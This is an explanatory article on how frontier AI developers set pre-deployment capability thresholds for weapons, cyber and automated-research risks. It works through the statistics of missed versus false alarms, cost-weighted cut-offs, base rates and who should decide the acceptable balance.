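# Pre-deployment capability thresholds and the trade-off between missed and false alarms

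## What a capability threshold decides and how it can be wrong

Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They mainly test whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems or automate AI research. For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold in advance. If a model reaches that level of ability, the company must add safeguards, delay the release or stop.

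Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed late that year and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would treat severe risks as intolerable unless adequately mitigated (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

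The people who decide on a release mostly work for the company or sit on its boards. They use test scores and expert opinions, and they can err in two ways. A missed alarm, or false negative, occurs when a model has reached the threshold but the test gives no warning. The company then releases the model under safeguards meant for a weaker one. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the test gives a warning about a model that is still below the threshold. Customers then wait unnecessarily, or biologists and security engineers doing legitimate work face filters and identity checks that the model's abilities don't justify.

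### Risk, capability, indicator and cut-off

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two easily confused limits, risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries have had such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, without specifying a probability of harm.

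Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but, for now, less usable, because estimates of the risk from AI are still highly unreliable. They propose that a company first choose a risk threshold, then map the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and use that map to find the ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That ability becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to release the model. The map can be wrong, however, and put the capability threshold in the wrong place. Releasing the model may then be a mistake even if a test correctly measures what it can do.

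Testers measure an indicator of a capability, such as a benchmark score, because nobody can observe the capability directly. They raise the alarm when the indicator reaches a chosen value, the cut-off.

For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one capability threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The rest of this example is invented to show how the parts fit together. The risk threshold behind that capability threshold might be that releasing the model must not raise the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. The indicator could be the model's score on laboratory troubleshooting questions, or the uplift that testers find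 in a trial, meaning how much better novices do at a task with the model than without it. If the indicator is the question score, the cut-off might be 60% correct.

The same policy has a second threshold, for novel weapons. It concerns a well-funded team that, without the model's help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A high score on questions about published laboratory methods is relevant to the first threshold but is little evidence about the second, so a cut-off that works for one can't be assumed to work for the other.

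OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model reaches the company's "Critical" cyber threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. A matching risk threshold, in a form Koessler and colleagues suggest, would cap the increase in the likelihood that criminals use the model to cause a stated amount of economic damage. Testers might use as an indicator the share of simulated company networks that the model breaks into unaided, with a cut-off at one in five (again an invented figure). A simulated network may be easier to break into than a well-defended real one, or harder in some irrelevant way, and either difference can lead testers to misjudge whether the model has reached the threshold.

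Company documents use these words more loosely. Anthropic, for instance, writes of "risk thresholds" when it means the levels in its table of capabilities.

### How three companies use thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. For each threshold, its main table lists what Anthropic plans to do on its own and what it recommends for the whole industry. The table covers two weapons thresholds, one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. At the first weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and access controls. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that the model will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, but it declines to commit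 unconditionally to following the industry-wide recommendations itself.

Earlier versions were stricter on this point. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next level. One remaining commitment to delay applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing the board. Both the board and the Trust must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers pose anyway.

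OpenAI uses two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", in each category it tracks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists these categories as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. A system at High needs safeguards before deployment, and a system at Critical needs stronger safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was still using the two levels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and released it only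 to vetted customers, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

"Before release" now also means before a company's own employees use a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside customers. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

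Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.1, released on 17 April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning evaluations, continues with a broader analysis of the model and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The company also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. An alert threshold is a cut-off set deliberately early to allow this. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

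The same objection applies to some degree to all three, because people interpret the scores before making a decision. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as test results when it concluded in August that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

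### The four outcomes of a test

Suppose that developers test 100 models, 10 of which are past some threshold. The test correctly flags 80% of the models past the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of the models below it. These hypothetical figures keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Past the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 correct alarms | 9 false alarms | 17 |
| No alarm | 2 missed alarms | 81 correct clearances | 83 |
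| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Every rate in the subject is one of these numbers divided by another.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of tested models past the threshold | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Sensitivity: share of models past the threshold that the test flags | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Miss rate: one minus sensitivity | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| False-alarm rate: share of models below the threshold that the test flags | 9 / 90 | 10% |
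| Specificity: one minus the false-alarm rate | 81 / 90 | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8 / 17 | 47% |
| Share of clearances that are wrong | 2 / 83 | 2.4% |

Although the false-alarm rate here is 10%, more than half of the alarms are wrong (9 of 17), because a tenth of the 90 models below the threshold is 9, and only 8 alarms are correct. People often confuse these two rates, usually by forgetting that the false-alarm rate is a fraction of the models below the threshold, not of the alarms. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are right is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), here 0.08 / 0.17.

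The two figures for misses are just as easy to mix up. A developer could truthfully announce that only 2.4% of its clearances are wrong, and a critic could truthfully reply that the test clears one in five dangerous models. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because the test gets 89 of the 100 models right, while one that never raised an alarm would get 90 right and miss every dangerous model.

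Error rates also depend on which models are tested. If the 90 are joined by another 100 small models that no sensible test would flag, the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 4.7% (9 of 190), although the test has not changed. Sensitivity varies with the models too, since one far past the threshold is easier to catch than one that has only just reached it, and a single figure averages over both. Anyone who quotes an error rate should therefore describe the models used to measure it.

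Lowering the cut-off would catch some of the 2 missed models but cause more false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse. Where to set the cut-off depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of error is.

### Nobody has the true answers

Calculating these rates requires knowing which models are past the threshold and which are below it. Nobody has this information for real models, so developers can rarely measure the rates directly.

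It is hard to tell whether a threshold decision was right, partly because nobody will run the decisive experiment of giving novices a model and pathogens to see whether they produce a weapon. Observing what happens after the decision doesn't settle the question either. If a company raises the alarm, adds safeguards and no attack follows, the alarm may have been false or the safeguards may have worked. If it clears a model and no attack follows, that is only weak evidence that the decision was right, because catastrophic attacks are rare whatever the model can do.

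Whether a model crosses a threshold is open to argument, since "significantly help" has no agreed measure. Definitions also change. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that it revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to track the danger better. Such a revision can change whether a model crosses the threshold even when the model stays the same. In February, on the same page, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

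Well-informed parties can disagree even when they have much the same evidence. METR had extensive access to non-public data when it examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

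For the automated research threshold, it is unclear what belongs in the table. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes "or expects" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly due largely to automation. The second condition concerns a trend, and a forecast can satisfy it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expected future models, while holding, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. Both statements can be true, but a table with one row or column per model cannot record the first.

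Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because others can check whether an attack works. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Cyber with helping its researchers find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity, according to CNA. This is good evidence of real ability, but the Critical threshold requires a model to work without human guidance, and the result doesn't show how much GPT-6 Cyber could have done that way. Although a successful attack proves that a model is capable of it, a failed attempt may mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or gave the model too little time.

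Researchers can partly estimate a test's accuracy by using a stand-in for the truth. They compare a quick test with a more thorough one, or with an expert panel's verdict, and count the disagreements. The resulting "sensitivity" measures only agreement with the stand-in. If both tests share a weakness, such as poor elicitation (the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time used to bring out a model's best performance), they will agree and both be wrong.

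### One indicator or several

Developers still have to turn measurements into an alarm. The simplest way is to set a cut-off *c* on one indicator and raise the alarm if the score *x* is at least *c*. The European Union's AI Act has such a rule. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and imposes stricter requirements on its provider, if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Koessler and colleagues say that training compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, but that a company can measure it easily and forecast it early in development. They would use it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and use capability thresholds to decide on safeguards.

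The alternative is a combined model, a rule or statistical formula that turns several indicators into one score or probability. It still needs a cut-off, because someone has to decide how high a score or probability is too high. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes a recent OpenAI proposal that could lead to either approach. OpenAI treats perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an "IQ" for models and suggests that developers could combine it with other tests. It adds that measures of intelligence do not by themselves guarantee that people can control a system.

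A single cut-off is easy to state in advance and easy for an outsider to check, but it fails whenever the indicator does not match the capability. A model that combines several indicators can draw on more evidence, but it needs weights. Statisticians normally estimate weights from past cases with known outcomes, which the field lacks. Company experts who weigh test results against their own impressions are also combining indicators, but without a written formula, which makes it even harder to find out how often they are wrong.

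## Weighing missed alarms against false alarms

Suppose a developer estimates a probability *p* that a new model is past a capability threshold. Whether *p* justifies an alarm depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let C_FA be the loss from a false alarm and C_miss the loss from a missed one, in the same unit, and assume a correct decision adds no loss.

An alarm is a mistake only if the model is below the threshold, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. Silence is a mistake only if the model is past the threshold, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. The developer should raise the alarm when the first figure is smaller than the second, which happens when

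*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The probability at which a developer should raise the alarm depends only on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the developer should raise the alarm when the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, that figure falls to 1/21, or 4.8%, and if a miss is 100 times as bad, to 1/101, or about 1%. At 100 times, a developer should raise the alarm even when it is 98% sure that the model is below the threshold, because a 2% chance of 100 units of harm is worse than a 98% chance of 1 unit.

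The formula is standard. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to alerts in security operations centres, whose staff watch computer networks for intruders. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of allocation. That paper treats a miss as half as bad as a false alarm, which puts the cut-off at two-thirds, and also tests other ratios from 0.1 to 9. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule for releasing AI models.

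A developer that never decides how much worse a missed alarm is than a false alarm still makes an implicit judgment about it when it sets a threshold rule. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) treats a factory's fixed cut-offs as rough approximations to a rule based on costs, and the same applies to fixed cut-offs for AI. For example, a developer that waits until a model is more likely than not to be past the threshold is treating missed and false alarms as equally bad.

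The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that of the models given a 5% chance of being past the threshold, about 5% are. Nobody can check this for dangerous capabilities while it is unknown which models are past the threshold.

Weighing the two errors also requires realistic costs. Most missed alarms would not end in catastrophe, so C_miss, the cost of a missed alarm, is an average that includes the many cases in which nothing happens. Suppose that releasing a model under inadequate safeguards adds one chance in 1,000 of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The missed alarm then costs $1 billion on average. If a false alarm costs the company and its customers $50 million, the ratio of the two costs is 20. These figures are invented, and models of expected harm are attempts to estimate the real ones.

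C_FA depends on what the alarm triggers. An unnecessary round of testing does much less harm than an unnecessary halt to a release. If C_miss is 100 and C_FA is 1 for further tests and 20 for a halt, the developer should order the tests at a probability of about 1% but halt only at 17% (20/120). This assumes that either response would prevent the whole loss. If a halt would prevent only half of it, perhaps because a rival is about to release a similar model, the relevant C_miss is 50 and the developer should halt only at 29% (20/70). It therefore makes sense for a company to have several alarms for one capability. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in other industries, which often set one limit above which a risk is unacceptable and a lower one above which operators must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

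### Two overlapping curves

A developer has to turn a test score into a probability before it can use the rule. One simple way is to assume that the scores of models below the threshold follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that the scores of models past it follow another normal curve of the same width, further to the right. Scores here are in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, with the first curve centred at 0 and the second at *d*, which is set to 1.5 for illustration.

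The curves overlap, so no cut-off separates the two groups cleanly. Halfway between the centres, at 0.75, the test misses 23% of the models past the threshold and falsely flags 23% of those below it. Moving the cut-off down to 0 reduces misses to 7% but increases false alarms to 50%. Statisticians plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off to get a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the cut-off moves the test along this curve. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a test that separates the groups better. With *d* at 3, both error rates at the midpoint would be 7%.

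To find the best point on the curve, start with a single score *x*. The height of the right-hand curve at *x*, divided by the height of the left-hand one, is e^(*dx* − *d*²/2). This is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable that score is for a model past the threshold than for one below it. Multiply it by the odds before testing, *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, and the result is the odds that the model is past the threshold. The developer should raise the alarm when these odds exceed C_FA / C_miss. Taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives the best cut-off:

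*x*\* = *d*/2 + ln[(1 − *b*)C_FA / (*b* C_miss)] / *d*

The first term is the midpoint between the curves. The second term lowers the cut-off when misses are very harmful or models past the threshold are common, and raises it in the opposite cases. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm and the base rate is 10%, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.9/2, or 0.45, and the cut-off falls from 0.75 to 0.22.

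| Base rate | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best cut-off | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2.21 | 76% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.22 | 10% | 41% |
| 10% | 100 | −0.86 | 0.9% | 80% |
| 50% | 20 | −1.25 | 0.3% | 89% |

When missed and false alarms are weighted equally and few models are past the threshold, the policy with the lowest expected loss misses three-quarters of those models, which few people would accept for a weapons threshold. The other rows have false-alarm rates that would look like incompetence to anyone who had not seen how the errors were weighted.

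*Removable Defects* (2026) calls the cut-off "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that as the stakes rise the same detector must move along its ROC curve towards more alarms. How much the test helps also depends on the base rate. Suppose a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a missed alarm as 20. At a base rate of 10%, the best cut-off gives a loss of about 57 units per 100 models, with 37 from false alarms and 20 from the one model missed. Raising the alarm over every model without testing would give a loss of 90. At a base rate of 50%, the loss is 48 units with the best cut-off and 50 with an alarm for every model. A developer in that position gains almost nothing from the test and should either find a better one or apply the safeguards to every model.

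### Clearances near the threshold

The base rate also affects how much anyone can trust a test result. Here is the earlier 100-model example with the same test, but with 50 models past the threshold instead of 10.

| | Past the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 correct alarms | 5 false alarms | 45 |
| No alarm | 10 missed alarms | 45 correct clearances | 55 |
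| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The test's own error rates have not changed, but its alarms are now much more reliable, with 40 of 45 (89%) right, up from 47%. Its clearances are less reliable, with 10 of 55 (18%) wrong, up from 2.4%.

While frontier models are far below a capability threshold, almost any test will clear them correctly, because there is almost no dangerous capability to miss. As each generation gets closer to the threshold, the newest model is more likely to have crossed it, so a clean result from the same test is weaker evidence of safety. A company that cites its test's record of correct clearances is relying on results from when models were easy to clear correctly.

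If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer can accept a probability of up to 4.8% that the model is past the threshold. After a clean result on this test, the probability is still higher than that if the base rate is above about 18%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the limit is 1%, and a clean result is not enough even at a base rate of 10%, because 2.4% of cleared models are then past the threshold.

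Kaur, writing about tests for harmful outputs, reverses the calculation and asks how strong the evidence from a clean result must be. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is safe, a clean result justifies release only if it is at most a hundredth as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. In the table above, that ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which is too high. How much worse the regulator considers an unsafe release therefore also determines how many clean trials a developer needs.

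Tests probably also become less accurate near the threshold, because models just below it and just past it get similar scores. The score curves for the two groups then move closer together just as the base rate rises.

### Where a base rate could come from

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a cut-off that combines a base rate with a cost ratio, and suggests estimating the base rate from past cases that somebody has judged or from a calibrated statistical model. For dangerous capabilities, developers might estimate it from earlier models, trends or forecasts, but each is weak evidence.

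Earlier models are the closest thing to past cases for estimating a base rate, but they are less capable than the one under test. If none of a company's first ten models crossed a threshold, the estimated base rate for the eleventh would be near zero, even though it may well be the most capable model the company has trained. The tests on the first ten were also imperfect, and if they missed a model that had crossed the threshold, the estimate would be too low.

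A developer can account for progress by plotting successive models' scores on the indicator and extending the trend to estimate the next model's score. But the developer still has to know which score corresponds to the threshold, which is uncertain. A new training method can also make scores depart from the trend.

Experts can allow for a new method when they forecast, but without the true answers nobody can learn which forecasters are good. If experts have seen early test results, their forecasts already reflect those results, and a developer that combines the two counts the same evidence twice. Koessler and colleagues find similar weaknesses in estimates of AI risk generally, which rest mostly on modelling and expert judgment because there is little data from past incidents.

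When a developer can't settle on one figure, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* recommends working with a range and checking whether the decision changes within it. In the two-curve model, suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is between 5% and 50%. The best cut-off then falls from 0.72 to −1.25 as the base rate rises. A score above 0.72 justifies an alarm at any base rate in that range, and a score below −1.25 justifies a clearance. But about two-thirds of the models below the threshold, and a fifth of those past it, would score between the two cut-offs, where the right decision depends on the unknown base rate.

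### Capping the miss rate

A developer can set the cut-off without using the base rate *b* or the two costs. It chooses the highest miss rate it will tolerate, then finds the cut-off that causes the fewest false alarms within that limit. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed tests based on this logic in the 1930s. In the two-curve model, capping the miss rate at 5% puts the cut-off at −0.14 and the false-alarm rate at 56%. Capping it at 1% raises the false-alarm rate to 80%.

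The approach suits a regulator, who can write "no more than 5% of models past the threshold may go undetected" into a rule and hold every company to it. It also gives companies a reason to improve their tests, since a more accurate test meets the same cap with fewer false alarms. But it requires knowing the right-hand curve, the distribution of scores that models past the threshold would get, and few if any such models are available to test.

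The choice of cap still hides a value judgment. The 5% cap is the best choice only if a miss is about 34 times as bad as a false alarm when the base rate is 10%, or about 4 times as bad when it is 50%. A regulator that kept the cap fixed while improving models raised the base rate would in effect give less and less weight to misses. The cap also doesn't limit the share of clearances that are wrong, which would be 1.2% at the lower base rate and 10% at the higher one.

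Researchers usually limit false positives by assuming that there is no effect and accepting a 5% chance of wrongly reporting one. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) discusses choosing that figure by expected cost, an idea it traces to Wonnacott in 1986, but remarks that it seems reasonable to minimise false positives without assigning them a cost. In a trial of whether a model helps novices make a weapon, a false positive is a false alarm. In the two-curve model, capping false alarms at 5% would miss 56% of the models that exceed the threshold, so "no statistically significant uplift" can be very weak reassurance.

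*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) mentions the option of checking whether the upper end of the confidence interval, the range of uplift consistent with the data, is below the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the paper recommends a larger study. Clearing a model only when the whole interval is below the threshold limits missed alarms due to chance, but not those that occur because the test failed to bring out what the model can do.

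### Who pays for each mistake

The victims of a missed alarm may never have used the model or heard of the company. Harm from a cyberattack or an engineered disease can occur anywhere, and the company would bear only part of it, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that outsiders receive the benefits and bear the risks of these systems but have little ability to scrutinize or contest them.

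A false alarm costs the company revenue immediately and imposes delays and restrictions on users. In cybersecurity, it can even reduce safety by denying defenders the kind of help used to find the Firefox flaws.

A company that counts only its own losses will therefore choose a different cut-off from one that counts everybody's. Suppose society loses 100 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm, but the company bears only a tenth of the loss from a miss and all of the loss from a false alarm. The company's ratio is then 10, so it will raise the alarm at a probability of 9%, while society would want it raised at 1%. If customers bear half the loss from a false alarm, the company's ratio is 20 and its cut-off is 4.8%, which is still too high for society.

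The ratio also varies with the type of attack and the country. Raman and colleagues point out that new physical defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are often harder, slower and more expensive to put in place than software patches. They suggest it may be right to draw a firm line earlier for those weapons than for cyberattacks. They also note that infrastructure damage a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

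Lost benefits are hard to price. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators set the amount of benefit needed to justify the risk of one death. The regulators took the figure from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured benefits by company revenue. Applied to AI, that method would omit much of the value of a scientific advance, because that value may never appear in anyone's revenue. An estimate of C_FA based on lost sales would be too low for the same reason.

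### How much precaution

The main argument for accepting many false alarms is that some harms are irreversible. A company that delays a model by mistake can release it later, but nobody can undo an epidemic. A company can also withdraw a model that customers use through its servers, but Raman and colleagues stress that it cannot effectively recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published. Because so little data is available, they want developers and governments to "err on the side of safety".

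Some regulators go further and weigh large accidents more than in proportion to the number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, whose limit on the yearly probability of an accident is 100 times stricter for accidents that kill 10 times as many people. Taking the same approach to AI would steeply increase C_miss for the worst outcomes and so lower the cut-off.

If a miss is infinitely bad, the developer must raise the alarm over every model, because no test reduces the probability of danger to zero. Testing is then pointless. Raman and colleagues come close to treating misses this way when they call intolerable risks absolute and say that no benefit justifies giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them. Yet they also want regulators to give guidance on weighing risks against benefits before a model reaches the intolerable level, and they warn against thresholds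 so low that any detectable or statistically significant increase in risk counts as intolerable. Such thresholds would discourage developers from looking for small effects. Raman and colleagues would rather treat a small increase as a reason to investigate further, which fits the arithmetic above, since a response that takes little effort makes sense even when the probability of danger is low.

Heavy precaution also causes losses that are easy to overlook. A patient will never know that a filter delayed research that would have helped them. Koessler and colleagues report that critics say the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. If a false alarm leads to a long halt, C_FA may be far larger than the loss from the short delay that advocates of precaution have in mind.

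People may also stop taking alarms seriously. In the two-curve example with a 10% base rate and a ratio of 20, only 9 of about 46 alarms are correct. A release committee that has seen dozens of alarms and no disasters may start approving models despite alarms, even though the lack of disasters is little evidence of which alarms were false. Suppose the cut-off of 0.22 catches 90% of the models past the threshold, but the committee acts on only 80% of alarms. The company then stops 72% of those models. It would stop 77% if it used the midpoint cut-off and acted on every alarm. These numbers are hypothetical, and the effect could be smaller if the response to an alarm were automatic. But they show that more alarms can mean less protection, and that C_FA should include the trust in later alarms that each false alarm destroys.

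A developer might also argue that caution is pointless because a competitor will release a similar model anyway. For one company acting alone, this can be a valid reason to lower C_miss, as in the earlier halt example. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company estimates risk this way, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Who should set the balance

How heavily to weigh missed alarms against false alarms is a judgment about how much harm to some people is worth how much benefit to others, and test results cannot settle it. In a short opinion piece, *The Threshold Problem*, Freese (2026) calls the decision political and adds that whoever makes the calculation may have billions invested in going ahead. Other industries have no agreed answer either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing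 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Koessler and colleagues list the expected ratio of missed to false alarms among the main trade-offs in setting a risk threshold. They think regulators should ideally set the thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives where the harm falls on outsiders. Until regulators do, companies should at least define their own. Setting them before the results arrive makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable.

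Much of the literature agrees that companies should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable. Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents. Practice in AI falls short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers partly on whether they consult the public or seek guidance from regulators about acceptable risk, and gave one developer 0% on this criterion after finding no evidence of either.

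Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis is enough on its own, whoever carries it out. They say it is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions made under high uncertainty and struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. They list several alternatives, including robust decision making, which tests each option against many possible futures but has had little use in frontier AI. These limits are a good reason to distrust a single precise ratio, but a weaker reason to avoid stating one, since every cut-off implies a ratio anyway and people can at least argue about a number that is written down.

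Regulators may raise too many alarms because the public will blame them for a disaster but seldom for a benefit that never arrived. They also lack some of the information that companies have. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's vulnerabilities.

Under the cost rule, a regulator can fix the ratio while a company estimates the probability. The company could still avoid an alarm by assuming a low base rate. Koessler and colleagues see the same temptation to understate risk in risk estimates generally. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use more, and more varied, outside assessors.

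## Setting a cut-off on a single indicator

The cut-offs so far have come from invented score curves, but a real developer has to start from a danger and derive a cut-off from it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this for cyberattacks and works through every step with one example.

### From a threat to a number

In the example, someone must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help people attack critical infrastructure. Gekker and colleagues first ask whether experts will study the results or a score will determine the decision automatically, and which places and period the decision covers. They assume that experts will study the results and that the decision covers only one jurisdiction for the coming year.

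Next, they narrow the threat, because "someone attacks infrastructure with the help of AI" is too broad to test. They consider only insiders, specifically software developers who work at an infrastructure facility but have no background in cyberattacks.

They then look for the ability that would remove this attacker's bottleneck. The insiders can already program and know their employer's systems, so help with either would change little. But they have no way to get from a computer they can use to more important ones on the same network, a step security specialists call lateral movement. An ability also deserves attention if it covers the hardest part of an attack or lets attackers work on a much larger scale. OpenAI similarly defines High cyber capability to include a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola,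 Ball and colleagues, 2026).

The testers now need a task that measures the ability, and it is easy to choose one that measures something else. Gekker and colleagues imagine asking a model to find and use a flaw in a piece of code. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may write the attack from memory. The task then measures how well the model exploits known flaws, not whether it can discover new ones.

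Finally, they choose a reference level, which can be absolute or human. An absolute level might be finding a set number of the flaws on a fixed list. A human level might be that of a high-school student, or the best that attackers can currently manage without the model. For the insider example, Gekker and colleagues suggest an absolute level: the model's code must move through the network and be highly likely to evade standard security software.

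"High probability" still has to be defined as a number. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from Irregular, the company that Gekker and colleagues worked for, gives a method. Testers sort tasks by difficulty, run each one several times and plot the success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

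Suppose a model succeeds in 95% of attempts at level 1, 60% at level 2, 12% at level 3 and none at level 4. It has reached level 3 if the required success rate is 10%, but only level 2 if the required rate is 50%. If the danger begins at level 3, the choice of required rate alone determines whether there is an alarm. A rate as low as 10% can be reasonable because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65%. A higher required rate makes more sense where one failed attempt would alert the defenders.

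Companies do not show all of these steps publicly. Anterola and colleagues criticize them for setting thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and for often relying on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. The thresholds are also hard to compare. Google DeepMind's September 2025 cyber threshold concerned additional harm compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's High level describes what a model can do without specifying a baseline. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

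### Why the number comes before the test

Gekker and colleagues want a capability threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure, closely connected to the threat, and easy to resolve, meaning that experts who see the results will agree on whether the model has crossed it. They consider the last property crucial and say that people should argue about the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute at the final assessment does far more damage.

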